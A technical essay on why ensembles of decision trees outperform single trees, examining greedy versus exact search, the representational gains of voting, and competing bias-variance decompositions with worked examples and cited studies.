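Without a depth limit, the greedy learner in the example splits on x₃, then x₁, then x₂, which gives a perfect tree with eight leaves instead of four. Each leaf then has about half as many examples. When data are scarcer or noisier, this makes the leaf predictions less reliable, so some of the error from a bad search becomes variance, which averaging can reduce.

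Extra depth works here because there are only three features. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, studied the exclusive-or of two features, x₁ and x₂, hidden among many irrelevant ones. Every feature then has zero correlation with the label until the tree has split on x₁ or x₂, so the greedy rule picks its tests practically at random. With 1,000 features and a million examples, halving the examples at each level uses them up after about 20 levels, and 20 random picks include x₁ or x₂ only about 4 percent of the time. *Pure interaction effects unseen by Random Forests* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to the lack of any single-feature effect that would lead the algorithm to the pair.

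Tan and colleagues also worked out which functions are hard for greedy trees to learn when the features are independent coin flips, coded as −1 and +1, and only a few of them matter. Any function of such features is a sum of products, for example x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. If the products can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new feature, greedy trees can almost always learn the function from a number of training examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. The sum above meets this condition. The product x₁x₂, which is exclusive-or in this coding, does not, because it introduces two features at once. For functions that don't meet the condition, greedy trees need a number of training examples exponential in the number of features, while trees that minimize training error by exact search still need only a logarithmic number.

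Their lower bound applies to random forests as well as single trees, because adding votes doesn't help when every tree lacks the same signal. The result holds for idealized data, and real problems seldom have features with exactly zero effect on their own, but weak effects also cause difficulty. In the function αx₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the greedy algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/α² examples, so halving α roughly quadruples the requirement. *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees* (2026) notes that proofs for greedy trees usually need strong assumptions and rarely reach the best possible rates of learning, because each split depends on earlier ones.

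### Exact trees on real data

Until recently, exact methods could handle only a few hundred examples, so nobody could measure how far greedy search falls short of the best tree on data sets of realistic size. Newer exact methods use dynamic programming. The best subtree on one side of a split doesn't depend on the other side, so an algorithm can solve each subproblem once and store the answer. The solver that van der Linden and colleagues used finds the best depth-four tree in seconds for 100,000 examples with 100 features, but takes more than two hours for a million examples with 200 features.

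They compared exact and greedy trees on 109 data sets. At the same depth limit, exact trees were more accurate on new cases by an average of 1.3 percentage points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. Greedy trees without a depth limit did slightly better than exact trees of depth five, but they were five times as large. Earlier studies had contradicted each other because some gave both methods the same depth limit and others let the greedy trees grow without one.

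More data did not close the gap between greedy and exact trees at a fixed depth. In an artificial problem where the true function was a tree of depth three, depth-limited greedy trees leveled off at about 98 percent accuracy from 1,000 examples on, while exact trees reached 100 percent. On three real data sets, the largest with 940,160 examples, the depth-limited greedy algorithm eventually chose the same splits even as more data was added. As in the exclusive-or example, though in milder form, the algorithm makes the same mistake on every large training set. The mistake is therefore statistical bias, and a vote over such trees would repeat it.

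A better search can also make predictions worse when data are scarce. Van der Linden and colleagues note that Dietterich argued against optimal trees in 1995, saying that they overfit. In their own tests on small training sets, optimal trees did worse than greedy trees of the same depth when tree size was not tuned, but tuning removed the disadvantage. So some of what looks like search error in a greedy tree can help limit overfitting, and an ensemble that removed all of it would not always be better.

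### Ensembles of exact trees

Voting can help even when the search is perfect. The learner in the thousand-feature problem searched exhaustively and still gained from voting, and that gain must have come from one of the other two reasons. The computational reason therefore can't always be the main source of ensembles' gains, and an ensemble of exact trees may still gain from voting.

Exact trees do not necessarily make better ensemble members than greedy ones. In *Boosting Revisited* (2025), Akkerman, Ferry and colleagues compared the two on 20 data sets, with trees of depth 1, 3, 5 and 10. Most of their boosting methods were "totally corrective", which means that they recalculate the votes of all the trees each time they add one. With these methods, exact trees often gave better results in the first few rounds, but the final ensembles of exact trees were less accurate than those of greedy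 trees at every depth and on nearly all the data sets. An earlier study by Aglin, Nijssen and Schaus found mixed results on data sets of at most 958 examples.

Akkerman and colleagues conjecture that exact trees resemble each other too closely, so that each new one adds less. That would fit the variance formula, in which stronger members can make a worse average if they are more correlated, but they did not measure the correlation. Their depth-one results suggest that the training objective also matters. A tree of depth one has a single test, so greedy search already checks every possibility, and the two kinds of tree can differ only in what they optimize. The greedy algorithm lowers impurity, while the exact solver maximizes accuracy on the training examples. Since the losses were largest for shallow trees, some of the damage probably came from this difference in objective and not from the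 quality of the search.

AdaBoost was the exception, because its final accuracy was about the same with exact trees as with greedy ones, although single exact trees usually beat greedy trees of the same depth. The comparison comes from two studies with different data, but it is consistent with Dietterich's claim that an ensemble can make up for an imperfect search. It is weaker evidence about simple voting, because AdaBoost aims each new tree at the errors of the trees before it and so can also correct mistakes that independent runs would all share.

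## Can an ensemble represent functions that none of its members can?

Even a perfect search returns only the best hypothesis in the space it covers. Dietterich's representational reason applies when that hypothesis is still far from the truth and a combination of hypotheses that lies outside the space may come closer. His example of a diagonal decision boundary is simple enough to work out exactly.

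### Three staircases and a diagonal

If two classes meet along the diagonal of a unit square, a decision tree can approximate the boundary by splitting on x to make k vertical strips of equal width, then splitting once on y in each strip. The best y split is at the height where the diagonal crosses the strip's middle. The tree then misclassifies two triangles in each strip, one on each side of the middle. Each triangle has two sides of length 1/(2k) and an area of 1/(8k²). Over all k strips, the error is 1/(4k) of the square, or 6.25 percent with four strips.

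We can add two copies of this staircase, one shifted along the diagonal by a third of a step and the other by two thirds. If we divide the square into strips a third as wide as before, the three trees cut each strip at three different heights, and the middle cut is at the height where the diagonal crosses the middle of the strip. A point is above at least two of the three cuts exactly when it is above the middle one, so the majority vote follows the middle cut. The result is a staircase with 3k steps and an error of 1/(12k). With k = 4, the vote is wrong on about 2 percent of the square.

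The gain depends on how the staircases are spaced. Dietterich wrote in 1997 that different bootstrap samples shift the staircase, but nothing in bagging makes the shifts even. If each staircase is shifted by a random amount, its cut at any given x misses the diagonal by some distance between −1/(2k) and +1/(2k), with all distances equally likely. Ignoring the edges of the square, the average errors for k = 4 are:

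| Border | Share of the square misclassified |
|---|---|
| One staircase | 6.3% |
| Vote of three, shifted at random | 4.7% |
| Vote of three, shifted by exact thirds | 2.1% |
| Vote of 21, shifted at random | 2.1% |

It takes about 21 random staircases to match three well-placed ones. Whether the drop from 6 to 2 percent counts as lower bias depends on the definition of bias.

### The single tree that equals the vote

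The vote of the three shifted staircases is itself a decision tree. It needs 23 tests (11 on x and 12 on y), while the unshifted staircase needs seven. An algorithm that grows trees could in principle find the larger tree directly.

A single tree would need much more data to learn a 12-step staircase. One step of a k-step staircase is wrong on 1/(4k²) of the square, so with n training examples it makes about n/(4k²) mistakes. With 64 examples and four steps, that is one mistake per step, and moving a cut slightly will often remove it. Once the tree fits every example, the algorithm stops adding steps. For 12 steps to leave as many mistakes per step, n must be nine times as large, or 576. This rough estimate shows why three small trees can produce a border that one tree would not learn from the same data.

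Noise also adds more error to larger trees. Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, proved that the part of a tree's squared error that comes from noisy answers grows in proportion to its number of leaves. The 12-step tree has 24 leaves and the four-step tree has eight, so noise adds about three times as much squared error to the 12-step tree. Dietterich made the general point in 1997 that trees equivalent to a good vote are so large that a hypothesis space containing them would be "far too large for the available training data".

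With more features, the equivalent tree can be very large. Suppose the label is the majority value of 21 yes/no features. An ensemble of 21 trees, each testing one feature, represents this function perfectly. A single tree can stop along a path only when one side has 11 votes, so it needs 2 · C(21, 11) = 705,432 leaves. For the cases in between, *On the Trade-off between the Number of Nodes* (2023) reports that a forest of T trees needs a number of nodes at least proportional to (2ⁿ/√n)^(2/(T+1)) to represent the majority of n features. Going from one tree to three replaces 2ⁿ/√n with its square root, which for n = 21 lowers the bound from roughly 458,000 to 676, ignoring the constant factor.

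Tan, Agarwal and Yu found a similar weakness in trees that predict numbers when the target is a sum of separate effects from s features. A leaf uses only the training examples that fall into it, so the tree can't reuse what it learned about a feature in another part of the space. Even with the best possible cuts, its squared error falls no faster than n^(−2/(s+2)). Halving the error takes 64 times as much data if ten features matter and 2,048 times as much if 20 do, while the best methods for such sums need about three times as much. In simulations with 50 features, of which 10 or 20 mattered, the error of random forests fell markedly faster than that of single trees, but still more slowly than the best possible rate.

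These comparisons are between ensembles of trees and single trees, but other kinds of model can be as compact as a forest. Kumano and Akutsu showed that any random forest has an equivalent depth-three neural network whose number of nodes grows linearly with the size of the forest.

### If trees can represent anything, what is missing?

If there is no limit on tree size, a single decision tree can represent any vote of decision trees. The cuts of all the voting trees together divide the space into boxes, the vote is constant in each box, and some larger tree has exactly those boxes as its leaves. So if the hypothesis space were the set of all trees, voting could not produce a function outside it, and the representational reason would not apply. Dietterich therefore defined the reason in terms of the effective hypothesis space. In the staircase example, a tree with 12 steps is in the hypothesis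 space, but with 64 examples it is not in the effective one.

This answer makes the representational reason depend on the amount of data, which brings it close to the statistical reason. In 2000 Dietterich treated a true function that is a large tree as a statistical problem, because learning it takes a very large training set. He treated a true border that is not parallel to the axes as a representational problem, because no finite tree can match it. But with 64 examples, a diagonal border is hard to distinguish from a staircase with 12 steps. The learner would fit a few steps in either case, and voting would help for the same reason.

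The distinction is clearer when the number of leaves is fixed and the amount of data is unlimited, because any remaining error must come from what the trees can represent. According to *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (2015), the usual view is that forests have the same approximation error as a single tree. Arlot and Genuer's *Analysis of purely random forests bias* (2014) reached a different conclusion for simplified forests that place their cuts at random, independently of the data.

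A one-feature example shows how averaging can help. A tree with k equal leaves approximates f(x) = x with k flat steps and has a mean squared error of 1/(12k²). Averaging over all possible shifts of the steps gives a straight line that matches f exactly except near the ends. For smooth curves the match is not exact, but in Arlot and Genuer's simplest model, a single tree's squared approximation error shrinks like 1/k², while a very large forest's shrinks like 1/k⁴. Doubling the number of leaves divides the tree's error by four and the forest's by 16. Both errors go to zero as the trees grow, consistent with Dietterich's caveat.

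### Averages that stay inside the space

For some kinds of model, averaging cannot produce anything new. The average of the lines 2x + 1 and 4x − 3 is the line 3x − 1, and any weighted average of linear regressions is also a linear regression. The least-squares line already fits the training data better than any other line, so no ensemble of lines can fit better. The same holds for every hypothesis space that is closed under averaging, such as polynomials up to a fixed degree or trees that all share the same cuts. Neural networks of a fixed size don't form such a space. The average of two networks with ten hidden units each is a network with 20, though for very wide networks the extra units may add little.

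Classification is different because the members can vote. A linear classifier computes a score, such as x + 2y − 1, and predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. Consider three classifiers with the scores x, y and 1 − x − y. Averaging their scores gives 1/3 at every point, so the combined classifier predicts the positive class everywhere. A majority vote predicts the negative class at (−1, −1), (3, −1) and (−1, 3), where two of the three scores are negative, and the positive class at (1/3, 1/3), where none are. No linear classifier can make these four predictions, because (1/3, 1/3) is the center of the triangle formed by the other three points, and any half-plane that contains all three corners also contains the center.

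Voting can combine linear classifiers into a nonlinear one because it keeps only the sign of each score. Averaging class probabilities, which Dietterich described in 1997 as a refinement of simple voting, can do the same. Logistic regression converts a linear score into a probability through an S-shaped curve. At the point (−3, −3), the three scores above are −3, −3 and 7, and the probabilities are about 0.05, 0.05 and 1.00. Their average is 0.36, so the ensemble predicts the negative class, even though the average score is positive.

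In practice, ensembles of independently trained linear classifiers rarely represent functions that are far from linear. Dietterich pointed out in 2002 that some algorithms that learn a single linear rule are very stable, so even large changes to the training data hardly change the rule. Bagging such an algorithm produces nearly identical members, whose combined vote is also nearly linear. For these algorithms and for decision stumps (trees with a single test), he recommended AdaBoost, which directly fits the weighted sum of its members' votes.

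### How much can votes of simple members express?

A majority vote of decision stumps on one feature can represent functions that no individual stump can. For example, no stump can correctly classify three points in a row labeled +, − and +, because a stump's prediction changes at most once along the line. Three stumps can do so by majority vote if one predicts + only to the left of the middle point, another predicts + only to its right, and the third predicts + everywhere. The outer points then each get two votes for + and one for −, while the middle point gets two for − and one for +.

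Five points with alternating labels take five stumps, and the right answer then wins by only 3 votes to 2. The margin, which is the share of votes for the right answer minus the share against it, is 1/3 for three points and 1/5 for five.

Alon, Gonen and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Simple Learners*, proved that for any number of points and any labels, some weighted vote classifies every point correctly, provided the members meet a mild condition. Stumps meet it as long as no two points coincide. The vote's margin may be tiny, though, so the useful question is how much votes can express at a given margin. Statisticians measure the richness of a set of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way. Alon and colleagues defined a version for votes, the γ-VC dimension, which is the largest number of points for which every labeling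 can be produced by a weighted vote with a margin of at least γ on each point.

They showed that this number is at most about d/γ² for members with VC dimension d, apart from logarithmic factors. *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners* (da Cunha, Larsen and Zou, 2026) removed those factors and proved that some sets of members reach the limit. Halving the margin at most quadruples the number in general, but the gain is usually smaller for common kinds of member. It is roughly a doubling for stumps on a fixed number of features, and a factor of about 2.5 for linear classifiers in the plane.

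The number of features has a much larger effect on votes of stumps than on single stumps. The VC dimension of stumps on d features grows like log d, so increasing d from 100 to 400 adds about two points. For votes of stumps with margin γ, Da Cunha and colleagues found that the corresponding number of points grows like √d/γ, apart from logarithmic factors, as long as d is below 1/γ². At a margin of 0.01, that is about 1,000 points for 100 features and 2,000 for 400, up to a constant.

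### What the extra power costs

Picking the right function from a richer space takes more data. Da Cunha and colleagues proved that a learner that can rely only on its members doing slightly better than chance needs a number of examples at least proportional to the γ-VC dimension divided by the error it aims for. They also showed that bagging AdaBoost ensembles comes within a constant factor of this limit, if the dimension is measured at a somewhat smaller margin. The γ-VC dimension therefore measures both how much a vote can express and how much data it needs, so members that let the vote express more also make it harder to learn.

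The number of members gives another way to estimate the risk of overfitting. Alon and colleagues bounded the VC dimension of all weighted votes of T members by a multiple of T log T, so going from 10 members to 100 raises the bound about twentyfold. But the margin-based bound that Dietterich described in 2002 has no term for the number of members, so a large ensemble with wide margins need not overfit. He noted that this bound is loose, and that some algorithms that produce wider margins than AdaBoost do worse on new cases.

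Searching the larger space of functions that an ensemble can represent can lead to overfitting when the labels contain mistakes. In 2000, Dietterich added random label errors to some of his benchmark tasks, and AdaBoost overfitted badly while bagging still did well. He explained that AdaBoost optimizes the whole ensemble, so it searches a space that is usually much larger than a single tree's. Bagging doesn't search that space, so it has far less opportunity to fit the noise.

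In the same paper, Dietterich tested whether AdaBoost resists overfitting because it searches the larger space slowly. In his test data, the label matched one yes/no feature except for random errors, and the other features tended to agree with it. He compared ordinary AdaBoost on stumps with an aggressive version that recalculated all the weights after each new stump. Both versions minimize the same quantity, so in the limit they should be able to represent the same functions. The aggressive version made far more errors on new cases at first and then slowly improved. Ordinary AdaBoost did very well early on but overfitted as it added more stumps. Its early advantage can't have come from greater expressive power, and Dietterich attributed it to the slow, step-by-step fitting.

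## Does averaging reduce bias, or only variance?

An average of shifted staircases follows a straight line more closely than any staircase in it, and Dietterich counted gains of this kind as lower bias. Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that random forests also seem to "act to reduce bias", though the mechanism was "not obvious". *The Elements of Statistical Learning* attributes their whole improvement to lower variance. *Understanding Randomization in Greedy Model Search* (2025) contrasts these statements and adds that later papers claiming that forests reduce bias use different notions of bias. The textbook's proof is correct, so the dispute must be about what it leaves out.

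### Why the average has the same bias as its members

Take one point x, and let h₁ to h_B be the predictions of B members there. All of them come from the same procedure: draw a training set S, then run the algorithm on S with fresh random choices. Each member therefore has the same expected prediction, h̄. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, whether or not the terms are correlated, so the average A has

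E[A] = (E[h₁] + … + E[h_B])/B = B·h̄/B = h̄

Statistical bias is f − h̄, and it is the same for A as for any member. Expected squared error is noise plus squared bias plus variance, and the first two are equal on both sides. That leaves

**error of a member − error of the average = Var(h) − Var(A)**

Averaging improves on a single member only by reducing variance. This holds even if the members are inaccurate or dependent on one another, and even with unequal weights, as long as the weights sum to one and don't depend on the data. But every member must come from the same procedure. Boosting breaks this condition because each new member depends on the earlier ones.

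The claim that combining members leaves bias unchanged also requires averaging their predictions rather than taking a vote. If the correct answer is 1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a member is right two times in three, its expected prediction is 2/3, while a large majority vote predicts 1, which removes a bias of 1/3. With two classes, voting does preserve a member's most common prediction, as *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) proves for any odd number of independently trained copies.

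### The part of the variance that averaging removes

Let h̄_S be the algorithm's average prediction over all its random choices on one training set S. Add and subtract it:

h − h̄ = (h − h̄_S) + (h̄_S − h̄)

Now square both sides and average over random choices and training sets. The cross term vanishes because h − h̄_S averages zero on every training set, and the result is

Var(h) = E[(h̄_S − h̄)²] + E[(h − h̄_S)²]

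The first term is the sampling variance and the second is the within-sample variance. As in the formula with the correlation r, averaging leaves the first part alone and divides the second by B:

**Var(A) = sampling variance + within-sample variance/B**

Only the second term contains B, so any gain over a single member must come from that term. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024), in *Why do Random Forests Work?*, point out that all three of Dietterich's reasons therefore belong to the within-sample part. Dietterich takes the training set as given and considers the gain from combining several hypotheses learned from it. These may differ because the data can't tell them apart, because the search stopped in different places, or because each approximates the truth in its own way. All three kinds of difference appear in the formula as scatter around h̄_S.

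Curth and colleagues also write that a larger ensemble may reduce the sampling variance, but the formula shows that this can't happen when the members are drawn in the same way. A larger ensemble can reduce the effect of noise in the training answers, because part of that effect is within-sample variance. Suppose a tree predicts by copying one of two nearby training answers, chosen at random, and the noise in each answer has variance σ². The tree's prediction has variance σ², and half of that is within-sample variance from the random choice. A large forest predicts the mean of the two answers, which has variance σ²/2, all of it sampling variance. An ordinary tree that always copies the same answer has sampling variance σ² and no within-sample variance. So a forest can have less sampling variance than an ordinary tree, but never less than its own members.

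### Measuring error from the best learnable function

Curth and colleagues accept the proof but object to measuring error from the expected prediction, which may be one that no single tree could make. They propose measuring it from the best function the algorithm could have learned.

Let H_S be the effective hypothesis space for the training set S. At a point x, let h* be the prediction from H_S that comes closest to the truth f. Then

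representation bias = (h* − f)²

model variability = E[(h − h*)²], averaged over the algorithm's random choices

Curth and colleagues assign Dietterich's statistical and computational reasons to model variability, since both concern the risk of ending up with a worse function than the best available one. They assign the representational reason to representation bias, because it concerns how good the best available function is.

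To connect these quantities to the error, write f − h = (f − h*) + (h* − h). For any two numbers, (a + b)² is at most 2a² + 2b², because the difference between the two sides is (a − b)². Averaging over random choices gives

**E[(f − h)²] ≤ 2 · (representation bias + model variability)**

The factor of 2 covers a cross term that doesn't vanish here as it did before. Written out, the error on a given training set is

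representation bias + model variability + 2(f − h*)(h* − h̄_S)

The last term is zero when the best learnable prediction equals the average one, the case Curth and colleagues single out, or when the best learnable prediction is exactly right. In either case, the error is the sum of the two quantities.

Their example has two training examples and a tree that must separate them. Suppose, for illustration, that the examples lie at (0, 0) with answer 0 and at (1, 1) with answer 10. A split halfway along either feature separates them equally well, so the algorithm picks a feature at random. At the new point (1, 0), a split on the first feature predicts 10 and a split on the second predicts 0. The expected prediction is 5, but no single tree predicts 5 anywhere, because a fully grown tree has only two leaves, one for each example. An average of two trees predicts 5 at the new point when they split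 on different features, which happens half the time.

If the true value at that point is 6, the two ways of measuring give:

| | One tree | Average of two trees |
|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error | 26 | 13.5 |
| Squared bias, (f − h̄_S)² | 1 | 1 |
| Within-sample variance | 25 | 12.5 |
| Representation bias | 16 | 1 |
| Model variability | 50 | 12.5 |

The gain of 12.5 is all variance when measured from the expected prediction, but when measured from the best function, both quantities fall, and representation bias drops from 16 to 1. The pair average's best prediction is 5, the same as its expected prediction, so its last two rows add up to the error exactly. The single tree's last two rows add up to 66, and a cross term of −40 reduces that sum to the error. If the true value were 12, the cross term would be +20 and the error would exceed the sum, which is why the bound needs its factor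 of 2.

### The staircase counted both ways

Go back to the k-step staircase that approximates f(x) = x, and suppose the algorithm shifts it by a random amount each time. With the mean squared error of one staircase as the unit, and ignoring the ends of the line:

| | Error | Squared statistical bias | Variance | Error of the best possible version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One staircase | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
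| Average of three, shifted at random | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/9 |

In the statistical sense, a single randomly shifted staircase has no bias, because over many shifts its errors above and below the line cancel at every x. Averaging three such staircases cuts the variance to a third. No single staircase with k steps can get below an error of 1, but an average of three evenly spaced ones reaches 1/9. A staircase cannot represent a line, but the bias-variance formula counts the resulting error as variance because the random shifts spread it evenly around the line.

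If the algorithm always put the steps in the same places, the resulting error would be statistical bias, and averaging would not reduce it. Dietterich and Kong observed both cases in 1995. On the diagonal border, the stair-steps cancelled out, and bias errors remained only at the two ends of the line. The trees approximated a border with another slope using splits on the same feature, and made an average of 536 errors, of which 297 were due to bias.

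The staircase also shows a weakness in Curth and colleagues' definition of representation bias, which chooses the best function separately at each point. For any x, some shift puts the middle of a step on the line there, so a single staircase can be exactly right at x. The representation bias is therefore zero at every point, and averaging cannot reduce it. The definition was meant to capture Dietterich's representational gain, but it misses it here. It would capture the gain if the same function had to be used for all values of x, as in the last column of the table, and Curth and colleagues measured representation bias that way in practice.

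### Fifty retrainings and the best of them

Their main simulation has five features, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a target that is the sum of one curve or line per feature. There are 500 training examples with noise-free targets. The test inputs are the training inputs with each feature moved by a random amount of up to 0.1. For each type of model, they trained 50 versions on the same data, changing only the random seed, and picked the version with the lowest error against the true test answers. They used that version's error as a proxy for representation bias, and its average squared distance from all 50 versions as a proxy for model variability.

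Both quantities fell as the ensembles grew, as long as each split considered only some of the features. The error of the best version fell substantially and was lowest when each split considered an intermediate share of the features. Model variability fell quickly, especially for the most randomized trees. Curth and colleagues concluded that lower representation bias accounts for most of the advantage of a randomized forest over a single tree that considers every feature. They saw the same pattern with trees of only 20 leaves and on four real data sets (Miami house prices, superconductors, California housing and the biological response to molecules). On the real data, they had to use the recorded answers in place of the true values, so the choice of the best version partly depends on chance matches with noise.

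Ordinary variance reduction would produce nearly the same curves. Let b be the squared distance between the trees' average prediction and the truth, and v the within-sample variance, both averaged over the test points. If the trees vary independently and the test set is large, every tree has an error close to b + v, so picking the best of 50 gains little. The mean squared difference between two trees is about 2v. For forests of B trees, the error is about b + v/B and the difference about 2v/B. So as the forests grow, the proxy for representation bias falls from about b + v towards b, and the part it loses is within-sample variance.

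The comparison with a tree that considers every feature is even weaker. Such a tree hardly changes with the random seed, so nearly all of its error already counts as representation bias.

In the simulation, large forests beat the best of 50 trees, even though that tree was chosen using the correct answers. The variance formula can't express this result. A bad choice of tree can't explain the gap, so the representational reason probably applies, unless there are much better trees that the 50 seeds didn't produce.

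Curth and colleagues also stress that forests beat trees when the answers contain no noise. This is consistent with the variance account, because trees can disagree even without noise. The two-tree example has no noise and a within-sample variance of 25. At the training inputs, fully grown trees trained on all the data reproduce the known answers, so the forest and the tree made identical, perfect predictions there. The forest's advantage grew as the test inputs moved away from the training inputs, then shrank once they were so far away that neither model could predict well.

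### Is representation bias a usable quantity?

Curth and colleagues point out that representation bias can't be higher for a forest than for a single tree, because a forest can always consist of B copies of the same tree. The fall in representation bias therefore follows from its definition and doesn't guarantee that the forest will find a better function. They also note that model variability could rise or fall, because a richer space of functions also contains worse ones.

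With large ensembles, statistical bias can be counted as model variability. In the two-tree example, five trees can average to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, so they can predict the true value of 6 exactly and representation bias is zero. It is also zero for a forest of 1,000 trees, even though that forest would predict exactly 6 only about once in 20 billion runs and nearly always predicts something very close to 5. Its variance is 0.025, but its model variability is 1.025, because it is measured from the best prediction, 6, and so includes the squared statistical bias of 1.

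An algorithm with no randomness can learn only one function from each training set, so its model variability is zero and all of its error is representation bias. That includes error caused by an unlucky training set, which Dietterich's statistical reason was supposed to cover.

Representation bias and model variability are also harder to measure than within-sample variance. Retraining a model and comparing the predictions is enough to estimate within-sample variance, even without the correct answers. Representation bias and model variability both depend on h*, and finding h* requires knowing the correct answers, so they can be estimated only in simulations or on held-out test data. Statistical bias has the same drawback.

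### Older meanings of bias

Dietterich's wording in 2002 probably comes partly from the machine-learning sense of "bias", which he and Kong had set out in 1995. They distinguished absolute bias from relative bias. An absolute bias restricts the hypothesis space to certain functions, such as linear ones, and is inappropriate if the space contains no good approximation to the truth. A relative bias is a preference for some hypotheses in the space over others, as when tree algorithms favor small trees. It can be too strong, so that the algorithm passes over good hypotheses, or too weak, so that the algorithm has too many hypotheses to choose from.

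Dietterich and Kong then predicted how these would affect statistical bias and variance. An inappropriate absolute bias should always produce high statistical bias. A relative bias that is too strong should produce high statistical bias and low variance, even if the hypothesis space contains the true function, and one that is too weak should produce high variance. They tested the second prediction on their six-class problem by requiring at least 25 training examples in every leaf, which kept the trees small. Bias errors more than doubled, to 4,281, and variance fell by about four fifths, to 195.

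The problem Dietterich later called representational is an inappropriate absolute bias, so on these predictions it should come with high statistical bias. He made that link in 2002, when he also wrote that the rectangular regions of decision trees "can have high bias". His own diagonal border is a counterexample. He and Kong called the trees' bias inappropriate for the six-class problem because none of its borders ran parallel to an axis, and the same is true of the diagonal. Yet most of the errors on the diagonal border came from variance, which they found surprising.

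People often treat approximation error and estimation error, two terms from statistical learning theory, as the same as bias and variance. Approximation error is how much worse the best function in a hypothesis space does than the best possible function. Estimation error is how much worse the function in the space that best fits the training data does than the best function in the space. If the algorithm doesn't find the function that best fits the training data, the resulting difference in error is a third term, optimization error. Ulrike von Luxburg and Bernhard Schölkopf's survey *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) equates approximation error with bias and estimation error with variance. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) calls the pairs similar but not the same.

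Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, worked out the exact relation. For squared error and a family of related losses,

**bias = approximation error + estimation bias**

**variance = optimization error + estimation variance**

where "bias" means squared bias. The estimation bias is the error of the average model minus the error of the best model in the space. One would expect it to be positive, since nothing in the space beats the best model. But the average model may lie outside the space. Brown and Ali show two stumps, one predicting 6.1 below x = 1.6 and 9 above it, the other predicting 7 below x = 2.1 and 9.8 above it. Their average takes three values, 6.55, 8 and 9.4, and no single stump can do that. If such an average fits better than every stump, the estimation bias is negative.

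The staircase is an extreme case. Its approximation error is 1 unit and its estimation bias is −1, so its statistical bias is 0. Every staircase is as good as the best one, so the estimation error is also 0. Estimation bias and estimation variance add up to the estimation error, which makes the estimation variance 1. The approximation error appears in the variance, where averaging can remove it.

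Brown and Ali found the same cancellation in regression trees trained on 1,000 artificial data sets of 100 points each. Beyond depth six the bias fell to about zero, but the approximation error did not. They estimated the approximation error from the best of the 1,000 trained trees, which overstates it, because better trees of the same depth surely exist. Their general point doesn't depend on that experiment. They also proved that the estimation bias can't be negative when a hypothesis space contains all its averages, as the space of linear functions does.

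### Compared with what?

The unchanged-bias proof compares an ensemble with a randomly chosen member. Dietterich's representational reason compares it with the best hypothesis that its members could have been. A large ensemble's gain over a random member splits exactly into the gap between that member and the best one, and the gap between the best one and the ensemble:

| Example | Error of an average member | Error of the best member | Error of a large ensemble |
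|---|---|---|---|
| Nine features that fit seven examples | 0.44 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Shifted staircases | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two possible trees, true value 6 | 26 | 16 | 1 |

The average of the nine features beats a feature picked at random but not the one correct feature, so it gains only by avoiding a bad pick. The staircases are all equally good, so the gain comes entirely from representing something that no single staircase can. In the last row, avoiding the worse tree accounts for 10 of the 25 points gained, and improving on the better tree accounts for the other 15. The variance formula correctly counts the full gain in all three rows as lower within-sample variance, so it doesn't distinguish between these sources of gain.

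Some apparent contradictions in the literature come from an unstated choice of this kind. *Exogenous Randomness Empowering Random Forests* (2024) derives a squared bias for forests that is always smaller than that of a single tree. Its formula for the tree depends on which features that tree has split on, so the random splits count towards the tree's bias. Suppose a feature contributes an effect of size β, and a tree fails to split on it 30 percent of the time. The tree's squared bias under this formula, averaged over trees, is 0.3β². The forest's is β² times the chance that two trees both miss the feature, or 0.09β². Under the usual definition, a tree's expected prediction falls short by 0.3β, so tree and forest both have a squared bias of 0.09β², and the tree's remaining 0.21β² is within-sample variance.

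In practice, people usually want to know whether an ensemble beats the single model they would otherwise have trained, which is seldom one of the ensemble's members. An ordinary decision tree trains on every example and considers every feature at each split, while a tree in a random forest does neither. The forest tree's bias can be higher or lower than the ordinary tree's, and the proof doesn't show which. *When do Random Forests work?* (2025) explains that bagging has the same bias as a single bagged tree and a random forest has the same bias as one of its own trees, but that these two kinds of tree generally differ in bias.

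The alternative to an ensemble can also be a larger single model. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) studies models that fit a linear rule to randomly generated features. The members of these ensembles all have the same expected prediction, so averaging them lowers only the variance. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, adding features to one model or adding training data usually reduced error more than adding members did, because most of the error was bias.

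## Do random forests win by lower variance or lower bias?

In *Random Forests*, Breiman wrote that forests seem to reduce bias, but he inferred this from their accuracy and did not measure it. He noted that boosting can lower bias as well as variance, and that forests rivaled its accuracy without progressively changing the training set. The textbook account is that random splits help only by making the trees less correlated.

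The proof that averaging leaves bias unchanged doesn't show whether forests win by lower variance or lower bias, because random splits can change the bias of the individual trees. Most studies of this question therefore compare forests with bagging rather than with a single tree.

Breiman's own theory can't tell the two explanations apart. He proved that, if the trees are right on average, a forest's mean squared error is at most

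**ρ̄ · (average error of one tree)**

where ρ̄ is the correlation, across test cases, between the errors of two trees with different random choices. On the Boston house-price data, he estimated a tree's error at 26.3 and ρ̄ at 0.45, which puts the limit at 11.8. His estimate of the forest's error was 11.6. But ρ̄ compares errors, whereas r compares predictions. If all the trees miss in the same direction on the same cases, ρ̄ goes up, just as it does when the trees are too alike. A low ρ̄ can therefore come from low bias or from low variance.

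Breiman's regression results suggest that random forests win by lowering variance. On eight data sets, he compared bagging, forests and adaptive bagging, a method he had designed to reduce bias. Adaptive bagging cut bagging's error by 15 to 40 percent on three of the data sets, and forests cut it by about 10 percent on each of those. On the other five, adaptive bagging gave no improvement, but forests still cut the error by 6 to 13 percent on four. The gain from forests therefore hardly depended on how much bias there was to remove.

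### Random splits limit how closely trees follow noise

Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Randomization as Regularization*, investigated when random splits improve on bagging. They started from degrees of freedom, a measure of how closely a model's predictions for its training examples follow the recorded answers:

**df = (1/σ²) · Σ Cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ)**

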